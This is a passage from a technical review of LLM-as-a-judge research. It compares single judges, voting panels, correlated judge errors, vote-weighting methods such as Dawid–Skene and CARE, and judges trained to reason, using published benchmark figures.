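Using a stronger single judge doesn't reliably remove self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of responses of nearly equal quality, where a judge has little legitimate reason to favour its own. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased. Changing a judge's instructions can reduce the bias with less compute than a panel needs. When Yang and colleagues told each judge to compare the responses on separate qualities before deciding, the bias fell by 31.5% on average.

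One weakness of the test is that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which responses were equally good, so any preference the two models share counts as quality. Yang and colleagues compared these decisions with those of three human experts on deliberately close cases and found 79.8% agreement.

### Committees that must agree

A unanimity rule, under which a panel accepts an answer only if every member does, addresses a different problem, where accepting a bad answer would do serious harm. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) applied this rule to SQL database queries. Six open models each wrote queries for 82 plain-language requests about an online shop. A query counted as correct only if it returned the right result on ten different test databases. The same six models then judged the queries, without access to the correct one, in every possible committee of one to six members.

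Ullah and Serwadda scored each committee by the share of correct queries it accepted minus the share of wrong ones. A perfect committee scores 1, and one that accepts everything scores 0. The best single judges scored just under 0.4. Some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones.

If three judges each accept 60% of wrong queries and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept the same wrong query only about 22% of the time. In practice, going from one judge to two or three improved the scores slightly, but the best small committees only kept wrong acceptances below about 60%. The same wrong queries apparently fooled several judges. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected many more correct ones. That tradeoff might suit a team that sends rejected queries to a person, but probably not one that wants to automate most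 of its reviews.

The choice of judges matters as much as their number. When every judge must accept a query for it to pass, a judge that accepts everything has no effect, and one that rejects at random removes good queries along with bad ones. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models often appeared in the best committees. Ullah and Serwadda had chosen the six judges for their skill at writing queries, but that skill did not reliably predict how well they judged. CodeGemma, with 7 billion parameters, was among the best query writers but the weakest judge of the six. Code Llama was no better than chance at judging its own queries.

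Ullah and Serwadda didn't test majority voting, so we can't conclude from their study that unanimity is the better rule, even for SQL. All the requests also concerned one kind of database.

### Strong panels and weak panels

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison between strong and weak panels in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They measured how often a judge's verdict on two responses changes when the responses swap places. For each of 650 questions, the judges compared six answers in pairs. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the differences were subtle.

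The strong panel consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The weak panel consisted of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table gives the share of pairs with an inconsistent verdict, so lower is better:

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Best member of the strong panel | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Strong panel | 6.7% | 24.5% |
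| Best member of the weak panel | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Weak panel | 11.6% | 40.0% |

Both panels were slightly more consistent than their best members. The weak panel gained more on the easy set, perhaps because its members came from three companies, while two of the strong panel's three came from Google. The gap between the strong and weak groups was far larger than any gain from voting. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was inconsistent in 25.0% of pairs, against 40.0% for the weak panel. Even a single Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters did slightly better than the weak panel, at 38.8%.

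This is good evidence for choosing a better judge over a larger panel of weak ones, though it concerns consistency rather than accuracy. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. Feng and colleagues did find that less consistent models tended to make more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 13 models between inconsistency and error rate on RewardBench 2 questions. Nobody has shown that this relation holds for panels, and it might not, since voting can cancel random variation in verdicts without correcting a mistake the members share.

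Laddha and colleagues measured accuracy directly, on tasks much like Cohere's, where the judge has a reference answer. They tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters on maths, science and general reasoning questions, then formed all ten possible three-model juries from the best five. The juries were right between 88.82% and 89.61% of the time. Microsoft's Phi-4 alone was right 89.55% of the time, with a third as many calls. The best jury's lead of 0.06 percentage points is half the standard error the researchers report for a single judge, and they picked that jury from the ten after seeing the results.

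Kohli likewise found that nine judges from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform the best of them, because their errors were correlated. In both studies, the researchers used labelled data to choose the member they compared with the panel. A team without such data has to guess which model is best, and a panel protects against a bad guess, much as it would have in the Cohere study.

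Letting the judges debate doesn't fix a weak panel. In a debate, each judge reads the others' arguments and may change its verdict. Laddha and colleagues found that every debate they tried was less accurate than its strongest participant working alone. The best debate between different models reached 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest participant, apparently because a confident but mistaken judge could talk the others out of a correct verdict. Feng and colleagues tested debates between copies of one model and found that debate mostly made verdicts less consistent. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, inconsistency on the hard set rose from 38.6% to 65.1%.

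## Why judges share mistakes, and whether better weighting helps

The panels in the previous section rarely beat their best member by much, and the usual explanation is that the members make the same mistakes. Two studies from 2026, one with nine judges and one with 32, measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. Both relied mainly on questions that 100 people had already answered, so the researchers knew the most common human answer and how many people disagreed with it.

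### Nine judges on short questions

Kohli tested nine judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Given "A woman is shaking out a wet umbrella" and "It has been raining," some people will say the first sentence implies the second, and others will say it only makes the second likely.

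Kohli drew 1,000 items each from MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. The first two use the format above, while AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations better connects two events. For all three, Kohli treated the most common answer among the 100 people as correct. Another 1,000 items came from RewardBench, where the right answer doesn't depend on a human vote.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent votes |
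|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel's lead on MNLI was two items out of 1,000. On the other three datasets, it scored 2.5 to 6.5 points below its best member.

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. All nine judges were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. The nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality. So if a team accepted every unanimous verdict on this dataset without further checks, about one in eleven of those verdicts would be wrong.

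The panel stayed between 2.15 and 2.17 effective votes when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and added some randomness to the judges' answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, reduced effective votes to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. Another explanation may be that people answer such questions by intuition, and reasoning leads all the models away from the human answer in the same direction.

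The Cohere study agrees with these results more closely than Kohli suggests. Kohli says the two are compatible because Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average individual judge. This misdescribes the study, whose tables give separate scores for GPT-4 and each panel member. In those scores, the best member also beat the panel on three of the five question-answering datasets.

Some of the shared mistakes may not be real mistakes, because people also disagreed about the answers. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the panel's wrong answer. But contested labels can't explain all the shared mistakes, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the correlation on RewardBench was 0.44.

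The study has two other limits. In all four tasks, judges choose between two or three labels, so the correlations may differ when judges review long answers or code. The best judge also varied by dataset, with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B first on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first on SNLI, so picking it requires labelled data.

### How the simulation works

The last column of the table shows how accurate the panel would be if the judges' votes were independent. To estimate this for MNLI, Kohli sorted the items into three equal groups by how much the 100 people disagreed. Within each group, and for each correct label, Kohli counted how often each judge gave each label. For example, on neutral items in the group with the most disagreement, a judge might answer "neutral" 60% of the time, "contradiction" 30% and "implication" 10%. For every item, a simulation then drew a label for each judge from that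 judge's percentages, without regard to the other eight, and took the majority. Kohli repeated this 10,000 times.

The simulated judges are as accurate as the real ones, so the 22-point gap on MNLI comes entirely from how the real judges' mistakes coincide. Differences in difficulty between the three groups explain only 6.8% of the gap. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items in the same group, the average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.06.

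This doesn't mean a better voting rule could recover 22 points, because within each difficulty group the simulation treats all items with the same correct label as equally hard for a given judge, and human disagreement is only a rough guide to what models find hard. When judges fail together only because an item is hard for all of them, as in the 80/20 example, the simulation can count this as lost independence. With ten difficulty groups instead of three, the explained share of the MNLI gap doubled to 13.5%. The 94% is best read as the accuracy of an imaginary panel whose members find different items hard.

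### What 32 judges are worth

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise on the same three human-labelled datasets with 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Using newer models and a panel more than three times as large did not change the basic result. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes.

The panel's judges were worth more on other measures, because a right-or-wrong count discards information. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. A judge that picks the second label and one that picks the third are both counted as wrong, though three times as many people chose the second. Li and colleagues therefore compared the split of the panel's votes with the split of human opinion. Approximating that opinion as well as the panel did would take 2.3 randomly chosen people for MNLI, 3.8 for SNLI and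 3.4 for AlphaNLI. By their calculation, adding similar judges without limit would raise these numbers by only about 4% to 6%.

A third measure is how varied the judges' deviations from human opinion are, and by this measure the panel was equivalent to between 4.2 and 6.5 people. Such variety is a poor goal in itself. Among MNLI panels of equal size, the more varied ones nearly always matched human opinion better, but on AlphaNLI the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.42 at the sizes reported. Some of the variety on AlphaNLI came from judges that were further from the human answers.

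### Where the shared mistakes come from

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It analysed the answers of 349 models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face and 71 on another called HELM, both built on multiple-choice questions. On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

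Kohli instead measures whether two judges fail on the same items. Both measures matter when judges vote among several options, because shared failures do less harm if the judges choose different wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to see which features of a pair of models predict agreement on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more often. These results fit the common view that models with similar designs and training data pick up similar faults.

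Accuracy also mattered after adjusting for the other factors. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two average models, while a shared company added only 2.2 points. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models may be converging. But part of the effect may come from the measure. Strong models rarely miss easy questions, so the questions two of them both miss are more likely to contain a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

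Answer keys are sometimes wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions on which all 37 models' answers were marked wrong. All 37 models chose the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test, so a panel that looks unanimously wrong may be right.

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one would expect. In Kohli's MNLI data, the average error correlation was only 0.047 higher between models from the same company than between models from different companies. The three pairs with the most correlated errors all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the panel had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09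 of an average seven-judge panel. Li and colleagues likewise found almost no benefit from limiting nine-judge panels to one model per company.

Which company made the models seems to matter more on factual questions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) tested 12 models on medical exam questions and estimated correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within model families and about 0.4 to 0.5 between them. These figures describe a hidden variable in the paper's statistical model and run higher than Kohli's for the same data, but the gap between the within-family and between-family correlations is large. A plausible reason is that models from one family lack the same facts, while models from all families misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

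Shared errors also bias a single judge's ratings of other models. Kim and colleagues had the best model from each company grade the rest by comparing their answers with its own. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

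### Choosing members that fail on different items

If redundancy is the problem, a team can try to remove it when it picks the panel. Li and colleagues began with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models. They then tried every way of replacing one or two members, and among the panels that were more accurate than the original they picked the one with the most varied deviations. For panels of five, the results were:

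| Dataset | Best single judge | All 32 judges | Five most accurate | After two swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 68.6% | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| SNLI | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.9% | 87.1% |
| AlphaNLI | 93.5% | 93.0% | 93.8% | 94.0% |

The swaps raised accuracy by 0.10 to 1.10 points across both panel sizes and a fourth dataset, of toxic comments. The models removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked between 15th and last. On SNLI, Claude Haiku 4.5 (30th) and DeepSeek V3.2 (last, at 71.2%) replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro (first) and Qwen3.8-max (fourth). This swap raised accuracy by 0.25 points in the panel of five and 1.10 points in the panel of seven.

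A weak model can help in this way because one vote can change the panel's verdict only when the vote is close. Two strong models that nearly always agree vote as a block, and a weaker model that is right on some of the block's mistakes can change a narrow wrong verdict to a correct one.

The gains are probably smaller than they look. Li and colleagues searched thousands of panels and scored them on the same 1,000 items they had used for the search, and a gain of 0.10 points is a single item. When they replaced six of the 32 models and used all the available items, the swaps added between 0.03 and 0.26 points. The simpler result in the middle of the table may be more useful. Five good judges did better than 32 judges of mixed quality and beat the best single judge by 0.3 to 1.6 points, though the study again used the same items for choosing and scoring.

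Turkmen and colleagues kept their test items separate. They turned each medical question into two yes-or-no statements, one proposing the correct answer and one a wrong answer, so the models' task was close to judging. They used 80% of the statements to study the models' errors and 20% for the test. Their method builds a panel one model at a time and always adds the one that provides the most new information about the correct verdict. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If Y is the correct verdict, X the vote of a candidate model, S the votes of the models already chosen, and E and E_S the corresponding errors, the value of adding the candidate is

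gain = I(Y; X) − I(X; S) + I(E; E_S)

as long as the models' errors don't depend on whether the correct verdict is yes or no. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises a model that repeats what the panel already says. The third is positive because a known pattern of errors is useful. If two models tend to fail together, a rule that takes this into account can discount their agreement.

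A question about whether transport along a nerve cell's long fibre runs in both directions (it does) shows how such a panel can help. A group of mostly strong GPT models, with an average accuracy of 81%, got it wrong because nearly all the GPT models made the same error. A mixed group of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 72%, got it right by three votes to one.

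Over the whole test the benefit was modest. The best panel this method chose had five members and an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong about 16.9% of the time in a representative run, so adding four models lowered the error rate by roughly half a percentage point. Penalising similarity too heavily made the panel less accurate. When Turkmen and colleagues left out the third term, the method soon added Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, both about 66% accurate, and the panel's error rate levelled off near 17.3%.

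The method needs plenty of labelled data because it decides by looking up which verdict was usually correct for each exact pattern of votes. Five models can produce 32 patterns, while 13 can produce 8,192, most of which are rare or absent in the data. On general-knowledge questions, error rose from 14.1% with six models to 17.1% with all 13.

No method of selection can remove the part of the error that all the remaining models share. Turkmen and colleagues calculate how much is left when infinitely many models have the same accuracy α and the same hidden correlation ρ:

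lowest possible error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives the share of items on which each model is more likely to be wrong than right. With models that are right 80% of the time and a hidden correlation of 0.55, the panel's error can't fall below 12.8%. A single judge with 87.2% accuracy would match the panel.

### Weighting the votes

A team can count some judges' votes more heavily than others instead of changing the panel's members. For independent judges choosing between two options, the best weight for a judge that is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A judge with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and one with 70% accuracy gets 0.85, so one 90% judge outweighs two 70% judges.

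Kohli tested a simpler version, in which each judge's weight is its accuracy. On MNLI this raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%, because the weights were too similar to overturn a five-to-four majority. The nine judges were between 64.4% and 71.8% accurate, so even the five weakest had a combined weight of 3.30, compared with 2.78 for the four strongest. The weighting could only affect the result when labels tied, which happened on 11 of the 1,000 items.

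The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates the judges' reliability without labelled data. It takes the majority verdicts as provisional answers and counts how often each judge gives each label for each provisional answer. It then uses those counts to recalculate the most probable answer to every item, assuming the judges are independent. It repeats both steps until the answers stop changing.

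This method can fail badly when judges share mistakes. Suppose three of five judges always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time, while the other two judge independently and are right 80% of the time. The three form a majority on every item, so they look perfect, and the two better judges appear to be right only 62% of the time. The method then gives the three even more weight, and accuracy stays at 70%. Someone who knew that the three were effectively one judge could count them as a single vote, which would raise the panel's accuracy to 86.4%.

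In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. The AlphaNLI gain closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting, the most any stable method achieved on any of the four datasets. Kohli also tried weights based on the measured correlations between judges, which favor judges less correlated with the others. These weights closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but cut accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points. Kohli set the method aside as unstable.

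A more ambitious approach is to model the causes of the shared errors. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that judges' scores reflect true quality plus hidden influences, such as length, that affect several judges at once. Their method works in four steps:

1. Collect all the judges' scores on all the items, and work out how strongly each pair of judges is related once the other judges are taken into account.
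2. Split these relations into direct links between particular judges and broad patterns that run through many of them.
3. Break the broad patterns into separate factors, and treat the strongest as quality and the rest as bias.
4. Score each item by weighting the judges according to how closely they follow the quality factor.

This is CARE-SVD, the version for numerical scores. A second version, CARE-Tensor, sorts the judges into three roughly independent groups and uses how all three vary together to estimate the probability that a response is good.

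Zhao and colleagues checked that the factors were meaningful by adding two artificial judges to a panel of ten models and two humans. One artificial judge responded to length and the other to particular words. The method placed the length judge almost entirely on the bias factor, together with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that apparently also rewarded length. The two humans and most of the stronger models followed the quality factor.

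The table shows how accurately several methods chose between two responses or, in the second row, detected toxic comments. The panels had 11 to 20 judges.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Average score | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better response | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
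| PKU, safer response | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Stanford preferences | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat both the majority vote and the average on every dataset where it was tested. CARE-SVD was less dependable and fell well below the majority vote on the Stanford preferences. On six datasets with numerical scores, where Zhao and colleagues used only CARE-SVD, its error was 5% to 33% lower than a plain average's. The paper's headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error, compares CARE with a majority vote, which is a poor way to combine scores from 0 to 10. The reduction was 9% against the average on the same dataset.

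Weak supervision extends the Dawid–Skene idea to mixed sources of unreliable labels. Weaver, a 2025 system, uses weak supervision to combine reward models and LLM judges that choose among candidate answers. Weak supervision that ignores shared influences can fail in the same way as Dawid–Skene. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a standard version scored 70.5% on summaries, ten points above majority vote, but only 57.5% on the first PKU dataset, more than twelve points below majority vote.

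### Why the reported gains differ

CARE-Tensor cut errors on summaries by more than half compared with a majority vote, while Kohli's best stable result cut errors by 7%. Much of the difference probably comes from the judges. If all judges are equally accurate and equally correlated, no set of weights can beat equal weights, and Kohli's panel was fairly close to this case. Zhao and colleagues used models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and some of them contributed almost nothing. In the test with artificial judges, Mistral 7B followed the quality factor closely, with a loading of 0.80, while Llama 3.2 1B had a loading of −0.01. Giving such a judge less weight is an easy way to reduce errors, but a team could get much of the same benefit by leaving the judge out.

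Zhao and colleagues compared CARE with other ways of combining votes but not with the best single judge, whereas Kohli's panel was compared with the best single judge and lost. Majority voting got 51.7% on Chatbot Arena, barely better than guessing, so even a large improvement on it may leave the panel behind one good model. CARE also needs some labelled data in practice, since Zhao and colleagues chose its settings using 15% of each dataset.

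Kohli overstates his case when he says that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. Giving all the weight to one judge is also a weighting scheme, and the best judge alone closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. The 11% limit applies to the stable methods that Kohli tried. He didn't test CARE, but argues that it would meet the same limit because judges from the same family are hardly more alike than judges from different families. However, CARE looks for any influence that affects some judges more than others, whether or not they belong to the same family, and judges from every family can share a preference for length.

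CARE cannot correct a bias that every judge has to the same degree. It can also mistake a bias for quality if that bias is the strongest influence the judges share. Zhao and colleagues simulated this case, and CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance as the bias grew. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but it needed a small labelled sample to identify which of its factors was quality, and they had given it the correct grouping of judges.

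A labelled sample therefore seems hard to avoid, but even a small one can be useful. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 to 300 items. The same sample gives a first idea of which judge is best, although it can't reliably separate judges that differ by only a point or two. The sample has to come from the task at hand, because rankings don't carry over well between tasks. In Li and colleagues' pool, Grok 4.6 was the least accurate of the 32 models on MNLI and the most accurate on AlphaNLI.

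## Longer reasoning in a single judge

Choosing and weighting panel members can't fix a mistake that all of them make. A reasoning judge, which writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict, sometimes can, because it may notice the mistake when it rechecks its work. How much this helps depends on the task, the judge's training, and especially whether the judge was given the right answer.

### One comparison from start to finish

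Suppose a user asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3, but not by both. One response says 67 and the other says 51. A judge that answers at once has to go by which explanation looks more convincing. A reasoning judge might proceed like this:

1. It decides what matters. The question has one right answer, so correctness counts for more than style.
2. It works out its own answer. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, and 16 numbers are multiples of both, so it gets 50 + 33 − 16 = 67.
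3. It checks the responses. The first one matches. The second one subtracts the 16 twice, which looks like a slip.
4. It rereads the question to find out why the responses differ. "But not by both" rules out the 16 shared numbers altogether, so they have to come off twice, and the answer is 51.
5. It gives its verdict for the second response.

A judge that stopped after the third step would have picked the wrong response, and its own calculation would have made it more confident.

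In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models at Meta to judge, and the models developed much the same routine. They set out criteria, wrote their own reference answer, went back over the responses and compared them. A typical comparison took about 500 tokens, so reasoning described as long can fill only a page.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) measures these habits by searching judgments for words that suggest them. Words that suggest self-checking, such as "wait" and "verify", appeared in 63.3% of judgments by a trained 32-billion-parameter judge, compared with 52.8% for the model it started from. The share of judgments with words that suggest a comparison rose from 85.3% to 89.8%.

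Longer reasoning doesn't always improve a judge's verdict. In one of the paper's examples, two programs have to recognise powers of three without using loops or recursion. The original model rejected the second program on the grounds that its bitwise trick doesn't work for powers of three. The trained judge tried the first program on examples, reconsidered the ban on loops, noted that neither program contained the solution it expected, and chose the second. The paper presents this as the more thorough judgment, but if the original model was right about the trick, the trained judge chose a program that gives wrong results.

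### How a judge learns to reason

Few written examples of good judging exist for a model to imitate. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The developers only need pairs of responses for which they know the better one. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works in four steps:

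1. The judge sees a question and two responses, and writes several separate judgments. The Reward Reasoning Models wrote 16.
2. Each judgment earns a reward, here +1 if it picks the better response and −1 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then changes the model's weights so that the text of above-average judgments becomes more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely.

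If 12 of the 16 judgments are right, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct judgment counts +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all 16 are right, they all count zero and the model learns nothing from that pair. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the judge gets right only some of the time. The reward depends only on the final judgment, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument. With two responses to choose from, a random guess is right half the time.

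It is hard to find enough pairs of answers with a known winner. The Reward Reasoning Models were trained on about 420,000 pairs. For 180,000 of these, small models answered questions with known solutions, and a program picked one right and one wrong answer to each question. The rest came from existing preference datasets and pairs that GPT-4o had labelled.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judge on 22,000 pairs of responses without human labels. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse response is one that reaches the wrong answer. For 17,000 ordinary chat requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer serves as the worse response to the original request. It may be well written, but it should fit the original request less well. This method can label a better response even for open-ended requests, but the label is reliable only if that assumption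 holds.

They also trained against order effects. In one version, the judge earned a reward only if it was right with the responses in both orders. In another, it scored each response separately from 0 to 10, and earned a reward if the better response got the higher score. These are the results on JudgeBench, where a judge must be right in both orders:

| Judge | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
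|---|---|---|
| Llama without further training | 32.3% | 48.6% |
| Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 30.5% | 46.0% |
| J1, comparing two responses | 42.0% | 60.0% |
| J1, scoring one response at a time | 57.7% | 60.0% |

The models in the second row were trained on 800,000 examples of long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, yet they judged slightly worse here than the plain Llama models. But on RM-Bench, a test with subtle errors and differences in style, the same training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 69.5% to 80.8%. Long reasoning seems to help more reliably when the model has learned it by judging.

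The simpler explanation for the bottom row is that a judge that sees only one response can't favour the first of two. For the same reason, the smaller untrained Llama also did better when it scored responses one at a time (46.3%) than when it compared two (32.3%). DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 68.9%, so training didn't fully make up for the difference in size.

In early 2025, several groups developed similar judges, including RM-R1, JudgeLRM and DeepSeek-GRM. On RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 and Reward Reasoning Model scored 90.9% and 91.2%.

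### How much the thinking itself adds

*Reward Reasoning Model* tests the effect of length by limiting the number of tokens a judge can use for thinking. A judge that reaches the limit must stop thinking and state its verdict in at most 100 more tokens. On RewardBench, accuracy rose steadily with the limit for the judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Larger judges were also more accurate at any given limit.

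Cutting a judge off in mid-thought is a harsh test of short reasoning, though. A judge that has learned to answer at once makes a fairer comparison, and the paper includes one, called DirectJudge. It has the same starting models and training data but gives its verdict without reasoning:

| RewardBench category | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 32B, direct | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
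| Chat Hard | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Overall | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

Nearly all of the benefit is in the Reasoning category, which consists of maths and code. Thinking removed about half of the smaller judge's errors there and four-fifths of the larger one's. In the other categories, it had little effect or lowered scores. The larger judge lost 4 points on Chat Hard, and the smaller one lost nearly 5 on Safety.

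In the table, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters without reasoning added 10.2 points overall, while adding reasoning to the 7-billion-parameter judge added 2.0. On the Reasoning items, however, the small judge with reasoning nearly matched the large one without it, scoring 90.0% to the large judge's 90.9%. This supports Maurice's argument for deeper reasoning on the kind of work his mathematicians do, but supports it much less for judging chat.

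The same pattern appeared when judges picked the best of 32 candidate answers. A Reward Reasoning Model can compare only two answers at a time, so it ran a knockout tournament, which takes 31 comparisons. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the answer chosen by the 7-billion-parameter judge was correct 82.0% of the time, compared with 56.9% for GPT-4o's choice. Reasoning longer lets a small model redo a calculation but doesn't give it facts it never learned, and its lead was only 49.2% to 46.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

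### Thinking compared with other uses of compute

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked whether a judge with thinking turned off can match one with thinking turned on if it gets another kind of help. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, whose thinking mode can be switched on and off, so they could compare each model with itself. The judges saw every RewardBench pair in both orders.

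The help took four forms. Some judges saw worked examples first. Others got a rubric, a written list of criteria for that kind of task, or a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last method, aggregation, combined several verdicts from the same judge. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with compute relative to the plain judge:

| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
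|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
| Seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 7.2–9.0 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.2–1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.2–1.6 |
| Aggregation | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.5–2.5 |

On Chat Hard, aggregation added 1.6 points at three times the compute, while thinking added 18.7 points at 1.9 times. On Reasoning, aggregation added 0.7 points, while thinking added 19.0 at 2.45 times the compute. This is the most direct evidence in favour of longer reasoning, because both methods use the same model and differ only in how they use the extra compute. However, the votes all came from one small model, and a panel of different models might have gained more.

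The compute figures understate what thinking would cost in practice. They count arithmetic operations, and a model does about as many for each token it reads as for each token it writes, but providers usually charge several times more for written tokens. In a comparison with 1,000 tokens of input and a 10-token verdict, adding 900 tokens of reasoning multiplies the computation by 1.9. If written tokens cost three times as much as input tokens, it multiplies the price by 3.6. Thinking also takes longer, because the model writes one token after another, whereas several short verdicts can be generated in parallel. Even at the higher price, these numbers would make aggregation hard to justify.

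The large gain on Chat Hard seems to conflict with DirectJudge's results, since the 32-billion-parameter DirectJudge did better on that category than its reasoning counterpart. Training probably explains the difference. DirectJudge had learned what a subtly worse response looks like from hundreds of thousands of labelled comparisons, while the Qwen3 models had no training as judges and had to work it out for each comparison.

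Thinking helped the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, much more in some categories than in others. It raised accuracy from 64.0% to 83.0% on Chat and from 51.5% to 70.3% on Reasoning. It barely helped on Chat Hard and Safety, where the model scored 46.6% and 48.1% with thinking on, slightly worse than guessing. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum of ability before reasoning can help. That fits Chat Hard, where nothing they tried got the model to 50%. It fits Safety less well, because seven examples raised accuracy there to 58.0%, so the model could evidently do a little better than chance once it had seen what counted as a good answer.

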